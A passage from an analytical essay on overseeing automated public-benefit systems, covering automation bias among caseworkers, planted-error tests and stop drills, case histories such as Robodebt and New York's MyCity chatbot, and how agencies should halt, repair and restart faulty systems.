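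The first study found a similar pattern in the middle of the scale. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and around 30 percent of the others. The longer study found that, among referrals with the same correct score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was right. Investigators were also more likely to offer these families services or reopen an old case, which suggests that staff had judged well.

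Staff did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all flagged referrals and 57 percent of the wrongly flagged ones, so they overrode about 43 percent of the wrong flags. The longer study contains only 41 wrong flags, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the override rate would run from about 29 to 58 percent. Investigations that followed a wrong flag also seemed less likely to lead to services. Fogliato and colleagues interpret this as a slight tendency towards automation bias, at the one point where staff needed permission to disagree with the tool.

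This evidence is rare because no researcher could ethically show random wrong scores to people handling real reports of child abuse, and few agencies publicise such a fault. Its main weakness is that the fault did not affect referrals at random. Referrals that were scored too low may have differed from others in ways that staff could hear on the call. The studies therefore show that staff did not follow the score blindly, but not that they noticed it was wrong.

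In these studies, staff who were good at deciding individual cases apparently failed at the second task, recognising that the system was broken. For well over a year, more than half of the scores on the screen were too low. Fogliato and colleagues write that staff might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, which implies that they did not.

### Experiments since 2025

No recent experiment has tested officials deciding real benefit claims, but several have tested people in similar jobs. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) asked 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits 45 difficult questions about food-aid rules. A control group of 31 saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers set at levels between 53 and 100 percent.

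The best chatbots raised caseworkers' accuracy from 49 to 76 percent. To measure the harm from wrong suggestions, the researchers looked at 35 mostly harder questions. The control group answered 38 percent of them correctly, and a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by 18 percentage points. On the four easiest of these questions, accuracy fell from 75 percent to about 30 percent, so wrong suggestions misled many caseworkers who would have answered correctly alone. Caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04.

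Whether reviewers catch an error may also depend on its direction. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), Greek teachers saw student work with a deliberately wrong grade attributed to either a person or an AI. More than 1,300 teachers took part (Monash University, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*). They corrected lenient grades about equally often in both cases but were less likely to correct a harsh grade attributed to an AI, which widened the gap in fairness by 22 percent (Monash University, *AI blind spot*). A harsh grade resembles a wrongful refusal, the error that a benefits agency most needs its staff to catch.

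Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. The participants were just as likely to follow the advice whether or not the AI had been programmed to be fair, according to EU Policy Lab (2025).

Other results are more favourable to human reviewers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public on a target-identification task. The cadets were better at judging how far to trust an algorithm's advice, which may be due to military training or to the kind of person who becomes a cadet. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers noticed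 very high and very low scores, disregarded those in the middle, and seldom changed a decision to match a score. For an agency with staff like these, deference to the tool is a smaller concern than whether the tool has any effect.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how researchers test people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and no evidence of it in four others. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real work.

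Access to other information may matter even more. Gosciak and colleagues asked caseworkers not to look anything up, so they could check a wrong suggestion only against their memory. Hotline staff in Allegheny County had the call and the original records, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. Green's pessimism therefore seems justified for reviewers who see little beyond the recommendation, but too sweeping for those who have an independent source of information and time to use it. An agency can't tell from the literature which description fits its own office.

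### Planting wrong recommendations in the queue

Airport security has tested reviewers at work for longer than any other field. Since the 1990s, software known as threat image projection has inserted pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags. An officer who presses the alarm button sees a message that the threat was fictional, and one who doesn't press it sees a message that they missed a fictional threat. The inserted picture then disappears, and the officer can examine the real bag.

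A benefits agency can do something similar with copies of closed claims:

1. Experts choose old claims with a clear right answer and change the identities.
2. The test's controller attaches a wrong recommendation, modelled on errors that the system has really made.
3. The copies enter the ordinary queue at random times, and the caseworker decides them like any other claim.
4. A marker that caseworkers can't see blocks the letter and the payment, and the controller withdraws the claim as soon as the caseworker has decided it.
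5. The caseworker learns the result the same day.

No real claimant is waiting for any of these decisions, so a missed error harms nobody. But a benefit claim is harder to fake than an X-ray image because a caseworker may telephone the claimant or ask for a payslip, so the controller needs someone to respond. The test should include both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals, or staff could score well by approving everything.

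Some planted claims will be so difficult that staff would get them wrong even without a recommendation. To tell whether the difficulty or the recommendation caused an error, the agency gives the same claims to other caseworkers with the recommendation hidden. Gosciak and colleagues had such a control group, as did *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment in which both tutors and lay people made more wrong decisions when they saw a wrong AI suggestion than when they saw none.

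### Reading the result

Suppose ten caseworkers each receive one planted error a week for five weeks. They catch 31 of the 50, or 62 percent. The 95 percent Wilson interval is 48 to 74 percent, so the agency can say that its staff miss at least a quarter of such errors and perhaps half. The true uncertainty is a little larger because each caseworker's five results are not fully independent.

If colleagues who see no recommendation decide 42 of the same 50 claims correctly, or 84 percent, the wrong recommendation has lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points, with a confidence interval of about 5 to 39 points. Eight of the 19 errors made by reviewers who saw the recommendation would probably have happened anyway, and better training on the rules might prevent those. The other 11 look like automation bias.

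The results contain far too little data to judge individuals. Even if all ten caseworkers were equally good, there would be about an even chance that at least one would catch at most one error out of five.

The reference sample measures the system and its reviewers together, so the catch rate also helps to explain an alarm on it. If staff become less careful and their catch rate falls from 62 to 48 percent, the share of wrong recommendations that get through rises from 38 to 52 percent. Wrongful decisions of this kind would increase by more than a third without any change in the software.

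Many agencies instead count how often staff override the system, but two teams with the same override rate can differ greatly in how many errors they catch. Suppose each team reviews 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 62 | 10 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 38 | 90 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of errors caught | 62% | 10% |

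Team B would have done just as well by overriding every tenth recommendation without reading it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem in an experiment where 25 percent of the AI's advice was wrong. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5 percent of trials, but about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice, so the override rate made them look more vigilant than they were.

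A combined score can also mislead. In the same experiment, a display with more detail and explanations raised the share of trials that participants handled correctly from 61.8 to 66.9 percent, because they became more willing to follow all advice and most of it was right. But the share of wrong advice they caught fell from 43.8 to 35.4 percent. An agency should therefore report separately how often staff override wrong recommendations and how often they override correct ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. To measure under-reliance, the controller also needs to plant copies of claims with correct recommendations.

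### Stop drills

The controller can test whether anyone recognises a pattern by planting the same error in several claims, such as last year's income limit in ten claims spread across one office. Errors planted in single claims do not test this. The controller then measures how long it takes before somebody reports that the system, rather than one claim, is wrong. Staff need an easy way to report it and a reason to think someone will read the report. The Home Office had an inbox for reporting bad asylum summaries, but staff hardly used it.

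A stop drill tests the person who can order the system to halt. The duty officer receives a realistic alarm with invented figures at a random time, including Friday afternoons and days when the deputy is in charge. The control panel runs in drill mode, so an order to hold all refusals goes to the drill controller and does not affect real letters. The controller records when the officer opened the alarm, what they ordered and whether they chose the right scope. An agreed code word ends the drill if a real alarm arrives. As in tests of the alarm itself, some drills should involve no fault and have an innocent explanation that the officer can find, such as two weeks of claims loaded on one day.

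Frequent drills might lead officers to treat real alarms as exercises. With 12 drills and three real alarms a year, four alarms in five would be drills. With only four drills a year, however, even a perfect record would be compatible with a failure rate of about 50 percent. One compromise is to run a few unannounced drills to check whether anyone responds, and to test judgement separately by giving every officer and deputy the same written evidence.

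### Rare errors, workload and blame

People tend to miss things they rarely see. If one recommendation in 100 is wrong, a caseworker who reviews 100 a week sees about one error a week and may stop looking. Planting one more error a week doubles that number and probably keeps caseworkers more alert. This is good for claimants, but the measured catch rate then applies only while the planting continues. A low, permanent rate of planting is therefore better than planting dozens of errors in one week each year, which would measure the catch rate when staff are most suspicious.

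Workload affects how thoroughly people can check. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied 560 assessments that medical experts made with AI support. In about 7 percent of them, the expert gave up a correct judgement because of wrong advice. Time pressure did not change that percentage, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. An agency that measured only how often staff made errors would miss this effect.

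Disagreeing with the system also takes time. Suppose a caseworker has 20 claims a day at 20 minutes each, and every override takes another 30 minutes to explain. Three overrides use up the time for four or five claims, so a manager who counts completed claims penalises careful reviewers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction required extra effort.

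Fear of blame also discourages caseworkers from overriding the system, because they can partly blame the system if they follow a wrong recommendation but take all the blame if they override a correct one. The protection for officers who order a mistaken stop in good faith should therefore also cover caseworkers who override in good faith.

The tests can add to this fear. Staff should know that the agency plants claims, why it does so and who sees the results, but not when the next one will arrive. The agency should agree these terms with staff representatives beforehand. A sensible agreement would give individual results only to the caseworker and a trainer, and bar the agency from using them in decisions about discipline or pay. This is fairer to staff and helps keep the test results accurate. If people fear for their jobs, they will warn each other about suspicious claims, or override sound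 recommendations just in case, which would delay payments to real claimants.

### When reviewers fail

A low catch rate usually leads to more training. That makes sense if staff also fail on claims where they see no recommendation, because they may not know the rules. It is a weak remedy for automation bias, which in the research that Green cites survived both training and instructions to verify. The agency should first change the task:

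- Make agreeing and disagreeing equally easy. If an override needs a written reason or a supervisor's approval, so should accepting a recommendation to refuse.
- Put the original documents on the same screen as the recommendation, so that checking takes seconds.
- Give each caseworker fewer claims, or have them review only refusals.
- Ask for the caseworker's own decision before revealing the recommendation. Fogliato and colleagues note that experiments with this method have had mixed results.
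- Hide the recommendation altogether for types of claim where staff do better alone.

More explanation from the system can increase trust in wrong advice as well as right advice, so the agency should test it like any other change.

An agency can use planted errors to test whether a redesign works by randomly assigning caseworkers to the old or the new version. To detect an increase in the share of errors caught from 62 to 80 percent, with the usual 80 percent power, it needs about 96 planted errors in each version, and more if results from the same caseworker tend to be similar. A test with only 50 planted errors in total would probably miss an improvement of that size.

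If no version of the task raises the catch rate far enough, the agency should stop counting the reviewer as a safeguard. If the system isn't accurate enough to decide those claims alone, staff should decide them without it.

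## What happens when a system is stopped

Governments have stopped many automated systems, but there is little evidence that the systems' own alarms prompted them. In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues identified 61 systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had cancelled or paused. They asked researchers and civil society groups for examples, mostly in 2020, and searched news reports and government documents. Policing and justice accounted for 32 of the systems, and welfare and benefits for 12. Public bodies ended 31 after putting them into use, 9 after a pilot and 3 during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, many of them on facial recognition.

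| Factor in the decision to stop | Systems |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by an official body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| The supplier withdrew the system | 3 |

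Most stops had several causes, so the counts add up to 147. The legal actions include nine bans by city councils and about ten ordinary legal challenges. The official reviewers included inspectors general, privacy commissioners and an audit office.

None of the categories is an internal monitor. The closest is doubt about effectiveness, but Redden and colleagues do not record how often a measurement prompted that doubt. Baden-Württemberg in Germany came close to the ideal. It tried out a predictive policing system for four years, invited an independent review and then dropped the system. Among the 31 systems already in use, media criticism contributed to 17 stops, and an official review or legal challenge contributed to 18.

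The way Redden and colleagues found their cases probably exaggerates the role of outsiders. Suppose internal monitors stopped 100 systems and outside pressure stopped another 100. If 5 of the first group and 60 of the second became public, researchers would find 65 cases and attribute 8 percent of them to monitors. The sample also leaves out systems that stayed in use despite the same criticism, so it cannot show how often a newspaper investigation or lawsuit stops a system.

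### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic rather than machine learning. It took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported while on benefits. As with Michigan's averaging of quarterly wages, people who had worked for only part of the period appeared to have earned money while on benefits. They had to disprove the resulting debt, often with old payslips.

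| Date | Event | Effect on the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Government lawyers advise that the averaging proposal does not fit the law | None |
| July 2016 | The online version starts | Far more debt notices |
| March 2017 | Terry Carney, a tribunal member, rules that averaging alone cannot prove a debt | None beyond the case |
| April 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman criticises the scheme | Changes to letters and the website |
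| November 2019 | The government stops raising debts on averages alone, days before a court declares one such debt invalid | Halt |
| May 2020 | The government announces refunds | Redress begins |

Much of this history came out through a royal commission, which reported in 2023. The halt came 32 months after Carney's first ruling and almost five years after the lawyers' advice. The department neither appealed against his decisions nor changed its method. Tribunal decisions at that level did not bind later cases and were not normally published, so the next person with the same kind of debt had to argue the case from the beginning.

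The department had a good signal in these rulings, but nothing required it to respond. An agency can fix this by requiring a named official to respond whenever its *method* is ruled unlawful. The official would have to hold similar decisions, appeal, or explain in writing within a few days why the system can continue.

### Two other slow responses

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or other compulsory activities. A law that took effect in April 2022 gave officials discretion to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling certain payments, but the automated process continued unchanged. The Commonwealth Ombudsman later found that 964 people had lost payments this way by July 2024, when the department paused such cancellations, about 27 months after the law took effect.

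Some of the penalties have resumed, as The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) confirmed. Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, reported that the department justified the return by citing "necessary IT changes" and "improved guidance and training". The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, said that cancellations were due to resume on 26 October 2026 and that the rules had ended more than 80,000 payments in one year before the pause. That figure apparently covers a wider category than the Ombudsman's 964.

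New York City launched its MyCity chatbot for business owners in October 2023. In March 2024 The Markup, a news site, reported that the chatbot was giving illegal advice, for instance that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that landlords could refuse tenants with housing vouchers. The city strengthened its warnings to users but kept the chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams argued that the way to find and fix such problems was to put the chatbot into real use. In January 2026, 22 months after The Markup's report, his successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would end it, mainly to save money.

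The New York delay is the hardest of the three to excuse. Robodebt brought in money and the Australian penalties enforced a government policy, but switching off the chatbot would only have sent users back to the city's web pages and telephone lines. The city could also have blocked questions about wages and housing while it fixed the answers.

### The British benefits outage

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) halted its services within hours of detecting a cyber attack. It detected the intrusion on the evening of Thursday 26 November 2026, according to Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*, a summary of press coverage. *Pensions and benefits services remain down after 'cyber incident'* (Allingham, Lithgow and colleagues, 2026) reported that the department shut systems down that day, and an official notice followed early the next morning. No AI system had failed, though the prime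 minister said the attackers appeared to have used AI tools.

The department followed "well-rehearsed plans", according to the UK Parliament written answer *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). Self-employed Universal Credit claimants normally report their earnings online every month. During the outage, the department asked them to come to a jobcentre or had a case manager phone them, so that it could still calculate their payments.

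The outage tested a fallback under real conditions, though the first day was easier than it looked. According to Semblen, The Guardian reported that Friday's payments would already have gone out earlier in the week. A longer outage would have shown more clearly whether the department could keep calculating new payments.

Peters reported that the department promised people would not lose money over things they could not do during the outage. That promise is harder to keep for Personal Independence Payment (a disability benefit), Disability Living Allowance and Attendance Allowance, because Citizens Advice warned that claims for them cannot be backdated. People could claim these by telephone, and the charity advised anyone who could not get through to note the time of the call and how long they waited. An agency could spare claimants this work by logging failed calls and attempted logins itself.

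Universal Credit accounts returned on 2 December, while pensions and Personal Independence Payment stayed offline. Other public bodies have taken much longer to restore their systems. RBKC's *Nearly all Council services restored following cyber attack* (2026) describes how the London council took all its systems offline after an attack in December 2025. By July it had restored 94 percent of them and was still working through backlogs.

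| Case | Starting point | Time until the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | First tribunal ruling, March 2017 | 32 months |
| Targeted Compliance Framework | Change in the law, April 2022 | 27 months |
| MyCity chatbot | First report of illegal advice, March 2024 | 22 months, to the announcement |
| British benefits services | Detection of the attack, November 2026 | Hours |

The comparison is a little unfair, because an intrusion is easier to recognise than an unlawful calculation. But DWP also had a rehearsed plan, and nobody argued for letting the intrusion continue. A written trigger matters even more for a faulty benefits system, because it usually has defenders who can point to savings.

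### The first days after a halt

The agency should preserve the evidence before anyone repairs the system, since repairs can destroy that evidence. It needs a read-only copy of the model, its settings and prompts, the inputs as the system received them, its outputs, the staff decisions and the alarm history. Someone outside the team that ran the system should keep this copy. The agency must also suspend routine deletion of records and tell the vendor to do the same.

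One group can then look for the people affected while another looks for the cause. If the agency pays no one until it fully understands the cause, people may go without money for months.

A proposed cause should account for when the fault began, who it affected and how large it was. The team should also be able to reproduce the fault in a copy of the service and remove it by reversing the suspected change. "Human error" or "a data issue" is too vague to test this way.

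### Finding everyone affected

Suppose the experts found 7, 10, 8, 13, 11, 14, 9 and 15 wrongful adverse decisions in the eight weekly samples that set off the imagined agency's cumulative alarm. The fault raised the rate from 4 to 6 percent, but the agency does not know when.

For each possible starting week, an analyst can compare how well the counts fit a faulty system and a sound one. A week with $x$ errors is more likely under the fault by a factor of

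$$1.5^{x} \times e^{-4}$$

because a faulty week has an average of 12 errors and a sound one has 8. To score a starting week, the analyst multiplies the factors for that week and every later one. If the fault began in one of these eight weeks, and each was equally likely beforehand, the scores convert into the following probabilities.

| Starting week | Probability that the fault began then | Chance that reopening from this week misses nobody |
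|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 100% |
| 2 | 19% | 94% |
| 3 | 18% | 76% |
| 4 | 38% | 58% |
| 5 | 11% | 20% |
| 6 | 7% | 10% |
| 7 | 1% | 3% |
| 8 | 2% | 2% |

Week 4 is the best single guess, and in this example it is correct. But an agency that reopened cases only from week 4 would have a 42 percent chance of missing some of the people affected. Reopening cases from week 2 would reduce that chance to 6 percent.

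The wider search means reviewing about 15,000 refusals instead of 11,000. The agency's staff can process 3,000 claims a week by hand, so the extra 4,000 would occupy all of them for more than a week, and they may already be needed for the fallback. The agency should therefore narrow the search by computer first. If the release log shows an update in week 4, analysts can run all 15,000 claims through the earlier version of the system. The claims that get a different result should include the roughly 1,000 extra wrongful refusals that the update caused.

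Rerunning claims on the old version works only if the agency kept that version and the original inputs. If a data feed caused the fault, analysts have to correct the inputs first. The rerun should include withdrawn and lapsed claims, as the reference sample does.

People are much harder to trace when a chatbot keeps no record of who used it. New York could not have written to every business owner who received wrong advice about tips. An agency in this position can publish a correction and display it to everyone who returns to the service. It should not penalise people who can show they followed the wrong advice.

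### Putting decisions right

If 1 in 10 of the people wronged appeals and wins, as before, appeals would correct only about 100 of the 1,000 extra refusals. Appeals can also be slow. In *An Australian’s Struggle for Support in a System Primed to Punish*, O'Donovan (2026) describes a case in which the authorities granted a man an unemployment payment on 21 July 2025 and cancelled it two days later. The tribunal ruled almost a year after the cancellation.

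The agency can reverse some decisions immediately and have staff re-decide the others. It had already chosen to pay whenever someone had more than a 25 percent chance of qualifying. Claims that the earlier version would have approved are probably well above that threshold, so the agency should pay them now and check later. Both versions would have refused the remaining 14,000 claims. At the agency's normal error rate of 20 percent, about 2,800 of those refusals are wrong. That rate is below the threshold, so staff can re-decide all 14,000 as time allows. The fault did not cause these 2,800 mistakes, but it would be odd to find them and leave them uncorrected.

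When the method itself is unlawful, the agency should usually reverse every decision that depended on it. Australia did this after Robodebt by promising to refund debts based on averaging, without making each person prove their case. But repayment does not undo other harms, such as the lost homes and illness that Redden and colleagues describe. In September 2025, almost six years after the halt, the Australian government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

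A reversal must also reach every place the original decision went, such as debt collectors, other departments and the fraud records that a later model might learn from.

The letter to each person should explain what went wrong, what the agency has corrected, how much it will pay and how to challenge the result. It should not ask for bank details by text or email, because fraudsters imitate such messages. During the British outage, the Department for Work and Pensions warned the public that it would never message them to ask for this information.

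### Conditions for a restart

The IT changes and training that the Australian department cited do not by themselves show that the new decisions are lawful. In *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026), which opposes the restored penalties, claimed that they allow cancellation without human oversight and that the minister would not say she was confident the system was lawful. The department would have answered these claims much better by publishing a test result than by listing improvements.

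Restart conditions should describe results. The imagined agency could require all of these:

- The team has reproduced the fault and shown that the repair removes it.
- On the past year's 10,400 expert-checked claims, the repaired system recommends no more wrongful refusals than the last sound version did.
- The alarm detects the same fault when someone plants it again.
- The agency has repaid the people it can identify, or set a date for doing so.
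- Someone who does not run the system, such as the head of appeals, has approved the restart.

The agency should write these conditions before it knows whether the repair meets them. Otherwise a growing backlog will make whatever the team has achieved look sufficient.

Restarting the system in stages limits the harm if the repair has failed. Suppose the system first handles 1,000 of the 10,000 weekly claims, and experts check 200 of those each week. After two weeks they have checked 400, enough to apply the pilot's rule of stopping at 26 or more wrongful adverse decisions. A failed repair would cause about 80 extra wrongful decisions in those two weeks, compared with 800 after a full restart.

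A slow return after a full halt would also add to the backlog, by about 12,000 claims over two weeks at this level. If the agency had suspended only refusals, a slow return would add far fewer, because the system could keep recommending approvals for everyone while staff handled most of the refusals.

Some systems should not return, as Amsterdam decided about Smart Check, but the old process may have the same faults. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school in the 1980s whose program for sorting applications copied the pattern of earlier staff decisions and discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background. If the school had only switched the program off, the staff whose bias it had copied would have gone back to sorting applications. An agency that ends a system should therefore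 keep drawing its reference sample from decisions staff make without it.

### Sunset clauses

In all three slow cases, the system continued until somebody built a strong enough case against it. A sunset clause reverses this by ending a system on a fixed date unless its renewal is justified. Lawmakers already use such clauses elsewhere, as Texas has for many of its state agencies since 1977. For AI systems, the clause would put into practice Redden and colleagues' recommendation that governments prove a system is effective and safe, instead of leaving the public to prove that it is harmful.

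A sunset clause acts too slowly to replace an alarm. With a three-year term, a fault that begins at a random time would run for 18 months on average before the system expires. At 400 extra wrongful decisions a week, that is about 31,000 wrongful decisions. The clause is better suited to problems that alarms don't detect, such as a system that never worked better than staff or one whose legal basis was doubtful from the start.

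The main objection to a renewal clause is that renewal becomes routine. If Robodebt had needed renewal two years after its online launch, the decision would have come in July 2018, 16 months before the scheme was halted. But the same government had already ignored the tribunal's rulings, and it might well have renewed the scheme. A clause is more likely to work if the legislature or an independent body makes the decision, and if it must first review the error rates, a comparison with unaided staff, the latest test of halting the system, and any unanswered ruling against the method.

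Dependence on the system is a harder problem. If, by the renewal date, the agency can no longer cope without the system, legislators will have to choose between renewing a poor system and leaving people without money. The clause should require the agency to maintain enough fallback capacity throughout the term, and should schedule the renewal decision at least six months before expiry to leave time to hire and train staff.

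The vendor's contract has to allow for the same date. When Indiana's automated benefits system failed to work as promised, the vendor still expected the state to keep to the agreement. Redden and colleagues describe the long and expensive court battle that followed. An agency that can stop using a system but must keep paying for it has a strong reason to ask for renewal.
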